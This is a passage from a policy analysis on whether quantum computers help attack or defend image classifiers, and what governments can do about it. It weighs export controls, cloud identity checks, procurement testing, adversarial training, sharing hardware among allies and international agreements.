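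A machine with 33 qubits never needs a licence under these limits, however accurate it is. With amplitude encoding, it could hold an image of 8.6 billion values, far larger than any photograph in the experiments described earlier. An ordinary server with about 140 gigabytes of memory could simulate those 33 qubits. Export controls therefore can't deny an attacker the hardware she needs to attack a classifier that encodes a single copy of an image this way.

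Export controls could matter for a classifier too large to simulate, because the error-corrected machine it would probably need is well above the limits. But an attacker who can rent such a machine doesn't have to import one.

### Remote use

The 2024 rule covers exports of quantum computers, their parts, and the software and technical knowledge for developing or producing them. Its control entries don't mention customers abroad who run circuits on a machine that stays in the United States. National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) advises contractors to check whether cloud quantum services could count as cross-border transfers, so some services may still carry legal risk.

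The US closed a similar gap for conventional AI chips on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the items the rule covers, and quantum computers aren't among them. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

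The chip rule could affect attackers who simulate quantum classifiers only if they need a very large simulation. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units toward the limit and has 80 gigabytes of memory. A Chinese company could rent roughly 750 without reaching the limit, and their combined 60 terabytes could store the full state of 41 qubits. The largest quantum classifier in the experiments described earlier used 20 qubits.

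### Where the money goes

By mid-2025 China had announced about twice as much public investment in quantum technology as the United States. In July 2025 the EU published a strategy to make Europe a global leader by 2030, according to GPPi (2025), a think tank in Berlin. Bosticco (2026) argues that EU quantum policy still lacks strategic principles and recommends setting priorities. In 2024 Australia's federal and Queensland governments committed A$940 million to PsiQuantum, which plans to build a large photonic quantum computer in Brisbane.

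In November 2025 the US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, cut its list of critical technologies from 14 to six. One of the six is "Quantum and Battlefield Information Dominance", which the Department of War (2025) describes as a way to keep forces effective when an enemy contests the radio spectrum. The Quantum Insider's *Pentagon Elevates Quantum Tech to Core of Future Battlefield Strategy* (2025) says it focuses on jam-resistant communications and navigation. Applied AI is a separate priority, and neither description of the quantum one mentions protecting classifiers.

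Quantum classifiers fit this programme poorly. The official in charge, Emil Michael, wants to concentrate on technologies that can be ready soon and leave longer-term work to universities and DARPA, the department's research agency, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Department of War has since announced plans to invest up to $200 million in quantum sensing and timing within a year. An advisory board ranks quantum computers among the three most promising military uses of quantum technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but sensors are much closer to use in the field.

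Military testing rules are more relevant to adversarial attacks. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. In 2025 DARPA started SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks battlefield AI as an enemy would. Neither was designed with quantum computing in mind, but testers could add attacks made with quantum computers to both without a new legal framework.

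### Choosing without knowing who benefits

Nobody yet knows whether quantum hardware will favour defenders, attackers or neither. A government can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by preferring measures that help in all three cases:

| Measure | If hardware favours defenders | If it favours attackers | If it favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits | Useful if rivals can't copy the classifier | Useful until rivals build their own machines | No use |
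| Identity checks for cloud customers | Some use | Some use | Little use |
| Sharing hardware among allies | Useful | Useful for testing | Little use |
| Test teams with quantum computers | Useful | Useful | Useful for finding this out |
| Procurement rules on attacks and certificates | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Making ordinary classifiers more robust | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Limits on publishing research | Little use | Little use | Harmful |
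| International agreements | Hard to verify | Hard to verify | Little use |

The table covers only attacks on classifiers. A government may have good reasons unrelated to machine learning for taking some of these measures.

### Should governments deny rivals access?

If a defender has a quantum classifier that rivals can neither simulate nor copy, they would probably need a quantum computer of similar size to attack it. American companies build most of the leading quantum computers, and allied governments have export rules that match American ones. Each year a rival spends building its own machine would extend the defender's lead by up to a year.

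Export controls on parts make this harder for the rival. Superconducting machines need specialised refrigerators, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites the sale of such refrigerators to a Chinese research group as an example of an export that the US would normally refuse. Denying a rival these parts would also help if quantum computers turned out to produce better attacks on ordinary classifiers. A government that already keeps these controls because of codebreaking would get any protection they give classifiers without doing anything more.

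But export controls can encourage rivals to become self-sufficient. RUSI argued in a June 2025 commentary that Chinese government support had created the basis for a domestic supply chain years earlier, and that foreign controls then gave Chinese laboratories and start-ups a reason to use it. RUSI expects Chinese suppliers to export to Europe eventually. If they do, an attacker refused a licence by one country could buy parts from another.

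Export controls can also slow the defender's own research. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that more than half of US degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents. It concluded that requiring a licence for each employee from China and similar countries would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It therefore lets companies share controlled quantum technology with these employees if the companies report on it every year. Some experts fear that the controls will also split up international research networks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*.

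This drawback matters for quantum classifiers because nobody has yet built one with an advantage worth protecting. Researchers still have to find out whether a large classifier would resist attacks, and the people best placed to break it may be abroad. Controls also don't stop an attacker who simulates the classifier or trains an ordinary surrogate on its outputs.

Attacks on classifiers are therefore a weak reason to tighten the controls. Lowering the 34-qubit limit would restrict laboratory machines that an ordinary server can simulate. The limits would matter more if someone demonstrated a robust classifier with 50 or more logical qubits, but machines of that size already need a licence.

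### Checking who rents

A government that wanted to deny access to quantum computers would also have to cover cloud services, because a buyer who was refused a machine could rent time on one. Providers could verify their customers' identities and report heavy use, much as the November rule expects data centres to do.

Providers would find it difficult to tell an attacker from other customers. Training a surrogate as large as QVC200 takes at least 33 hours of machine time for one pass through 1,000 images. A provider that reviewed every customer who used more than ten hours in a month would notice this, but an attacker with four accounts would use only about eight hours on each. Once the surrogate is trained, an attack on one image takes under three minutes. The provider couldn't identify an attacker from the circuits either, because someone training a classifier for defence would run the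 same ones.

Identity checks would still make it riskier for a hostile state to use a company's machines in its own name. They would also help a provider trace a customer who used crosstalk to disturb someone else's classifier, a risk that exists whatever quantum computers can do for attackers. The checks should cost little compared with machine time at $100 a minute. But front companies could get around them, as could customers of a provider in a country without such rules.

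I think basic identity checks are worth having, but usage limits aimed at machine-learning attacks would burden researchers and be easy to evade.

### Testing before buying

A defence ministry has more control over what it buys than over what its rivals can rent. It could require the supplier of any classifier, quantum or ordinary, to report:

- accuracy on unaltered inputs, compared with an adversarially trained ordinary model of similar size;
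- accuracy under white-box, query and transfer attacks, including attacks computed on a surrogate fitted to the classifier's own answers;
- the results of an outside team that knows the defence and designs attacks to beat it;
- the share of inputs with a certificate, with the limit given as a change to the input and not to the quantum state;
- for a quantum classifier, how many runs each answer took, since too few runs can make an attack look weaker than it is.

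These tests would have caught several problems in the experiments described earlier. In the Melbourne benchmark, for instance, the attacker never tried to train a surrogate model on the quantum classifier's outputs.

The number of images tested also matters. In the earlier invented example, the quantum classifier's gain shrinks to five percentage points once the attacker has a quantum computer. With 250 attacked images for each classifier, as in the Melbourne benchmark, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the test could easily miss the gain or suggest one that doesn't exist. With 2,000 images each, the margin falls to about three points.

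Ministries need to take more care when requiring certificates than when requiring tests, because no supplier will qualify if the minimum is too high. The theorem of Dowling and colleagues can't certify an angle-encoded 784-pixel image beyond an ε of about 0.018. A contract that required certificates at 0.1 would therefore rule out any supplier relying on that theorem, even one whose classifier resisted every known attack. For now it would be better to require suppliers to report certificates than to set a minimum.

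For cameras, the ministry also needs physical trials, because certificates give little assurance against patterned glasses or a painted vehicle. Making and testing such objects adds cost and delay, and the delay shortens any lead the classifier has. The trials are still worthwhile, because a classifier that fails against a printed pattern is of little use even if it is deployed early.

### Does the test team need a quantum computer?

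Today's quantum classifiers are all small enough to simulate, so a test team needs only a simulator. If a supplier offered a larger one, the team could rent a quantum computer for the test. At the prices used earlier, computing attacks on 2,000 images would cost about $540,000, and training a surrogate for one pass through 1,000 images would add $200,000. The total is less than 5% of the $16 million a year it would cost to run the classifier on one camera feed. The real cost could be several times higher.

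The team should also compute attacks of the same strength on an adversarially trained ordinary network. If those work just as well, the ministry will know that it can find these flaws, and its enemies can exploit them, without quantum hardware. Even a small team could make this missing comparison, which would help governments decide on export controls and cloud checks.

Buying a quantum computer just for testing would be hard to justify now. The machine could be out of date within a few years, and the team would use it only when a supplier offered something too large to simulate. An intelligence agency with classified models has a stronger reason to buy one, because it may not be able to send them to a commercial cloud.

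### Strengthening ordinary classifiers

Most of the classifiers that armed forces use over the next few years will run on ordinary computers. Adversarial training protects these classifiers against many attacks, including the quantum-generated ones in the Melbourne benchmark, so a government that funds it will benefit even if no useful quantum classifier ever appears.

Adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training if the developer computes a ten-step attack on each image. It may also make the model less accurate on unaltered images, and it doesn't stop every attack. But developers can buy the extra computing now and install the resulting model on equipment already in the field.

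Much of the rest is ordinary security, such as limiting queries and protecting the trained model from theft. Defenders can also check important decisions against a second kind of sensor. An attacker who has to fool both a camera and a radar, for example, must do more than paint a vehicle. Ministries can write contracts that let them replace a classifier quickly, so that a successful attack stays useful for less time.

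I would fund this work before quantum classifiers, and support those mainly as research. I would reconsider that order if a quantum classifier beat a well-defended ordinary one of similar size and accuracy in an adaptive test.

### Sharing hardware, and keeping secrets

Allies that share quantum computers can test more designs without each having to buy a machine. The US exemption for countries with matching export controls already makes it easier to move equipment between them. The German Marshall Fund's *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology* (2026) says the United States, Japan and Europe see advantages in partnership but also face strong pressure to be self-reliant.

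Allies can share a quantum computer more safely than they can share a trained classifier. If ten countries use the same trained model, a leak from any one of them can expose all ten. If they use the same computer to train different models on their own data, someone who steals one model still has to find out whether attacks on it also work on the others. Attacks may often transfer between models with similar designs, so allies would have a reason to choose different encodings as well as different data.

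Restricting publication would do less good. Governments can't withdraw the main attack methods and the ways of building surrogates, which are already public. Open research also allowed Athalye and colleagues to expose defences that didn't work. A rule that kept such papers secret could leave a ministry relying on a defence that its enemies had already broken.

Secrecy makes more sense for a particular system. Researchers who found a way to fool a classifier in use could tell its owner first and publish once the owner had fixed or replaced it. A publication deadline would stop the owner from using secrecy to avoid the repair. The owner could also keep the trained angles and the exact encoding secret, as long as outside testers could see them.

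### International agreements

*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) proposes an international agency for quantum technology and AI. The comparison with nuclear energy is weak for attacks on classifiers. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but an adversarial example is a file that an attacker can compute on a laptop and delete afterwards. Even an inspector inside a quantum computing centre would struggle as much as a cloud provider to tell attack from defence.

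Countries could more easily agree on limits on using adversarial attacks than on who may develop them. They might promise, for example, not to alter road signs or medical scans in peacetime. Nobody could check this promise in advance, but a government that broke it would risk exposure if investigators found the alterations. The promise would be equally useful whether or not the attacker used a quantum computer.

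Existing institutions have offered little help so far. Krelina finds that coordination between countries remains fragmented, and that ethical and social initiatives on quantum technology rarely address arms control. He reports calls for new observatories or research centres to assess the technology's effects on peace and security. Such a centre could start by publishing common tests for adversarial robustness, which governments could adopt without agreeing on anything else.
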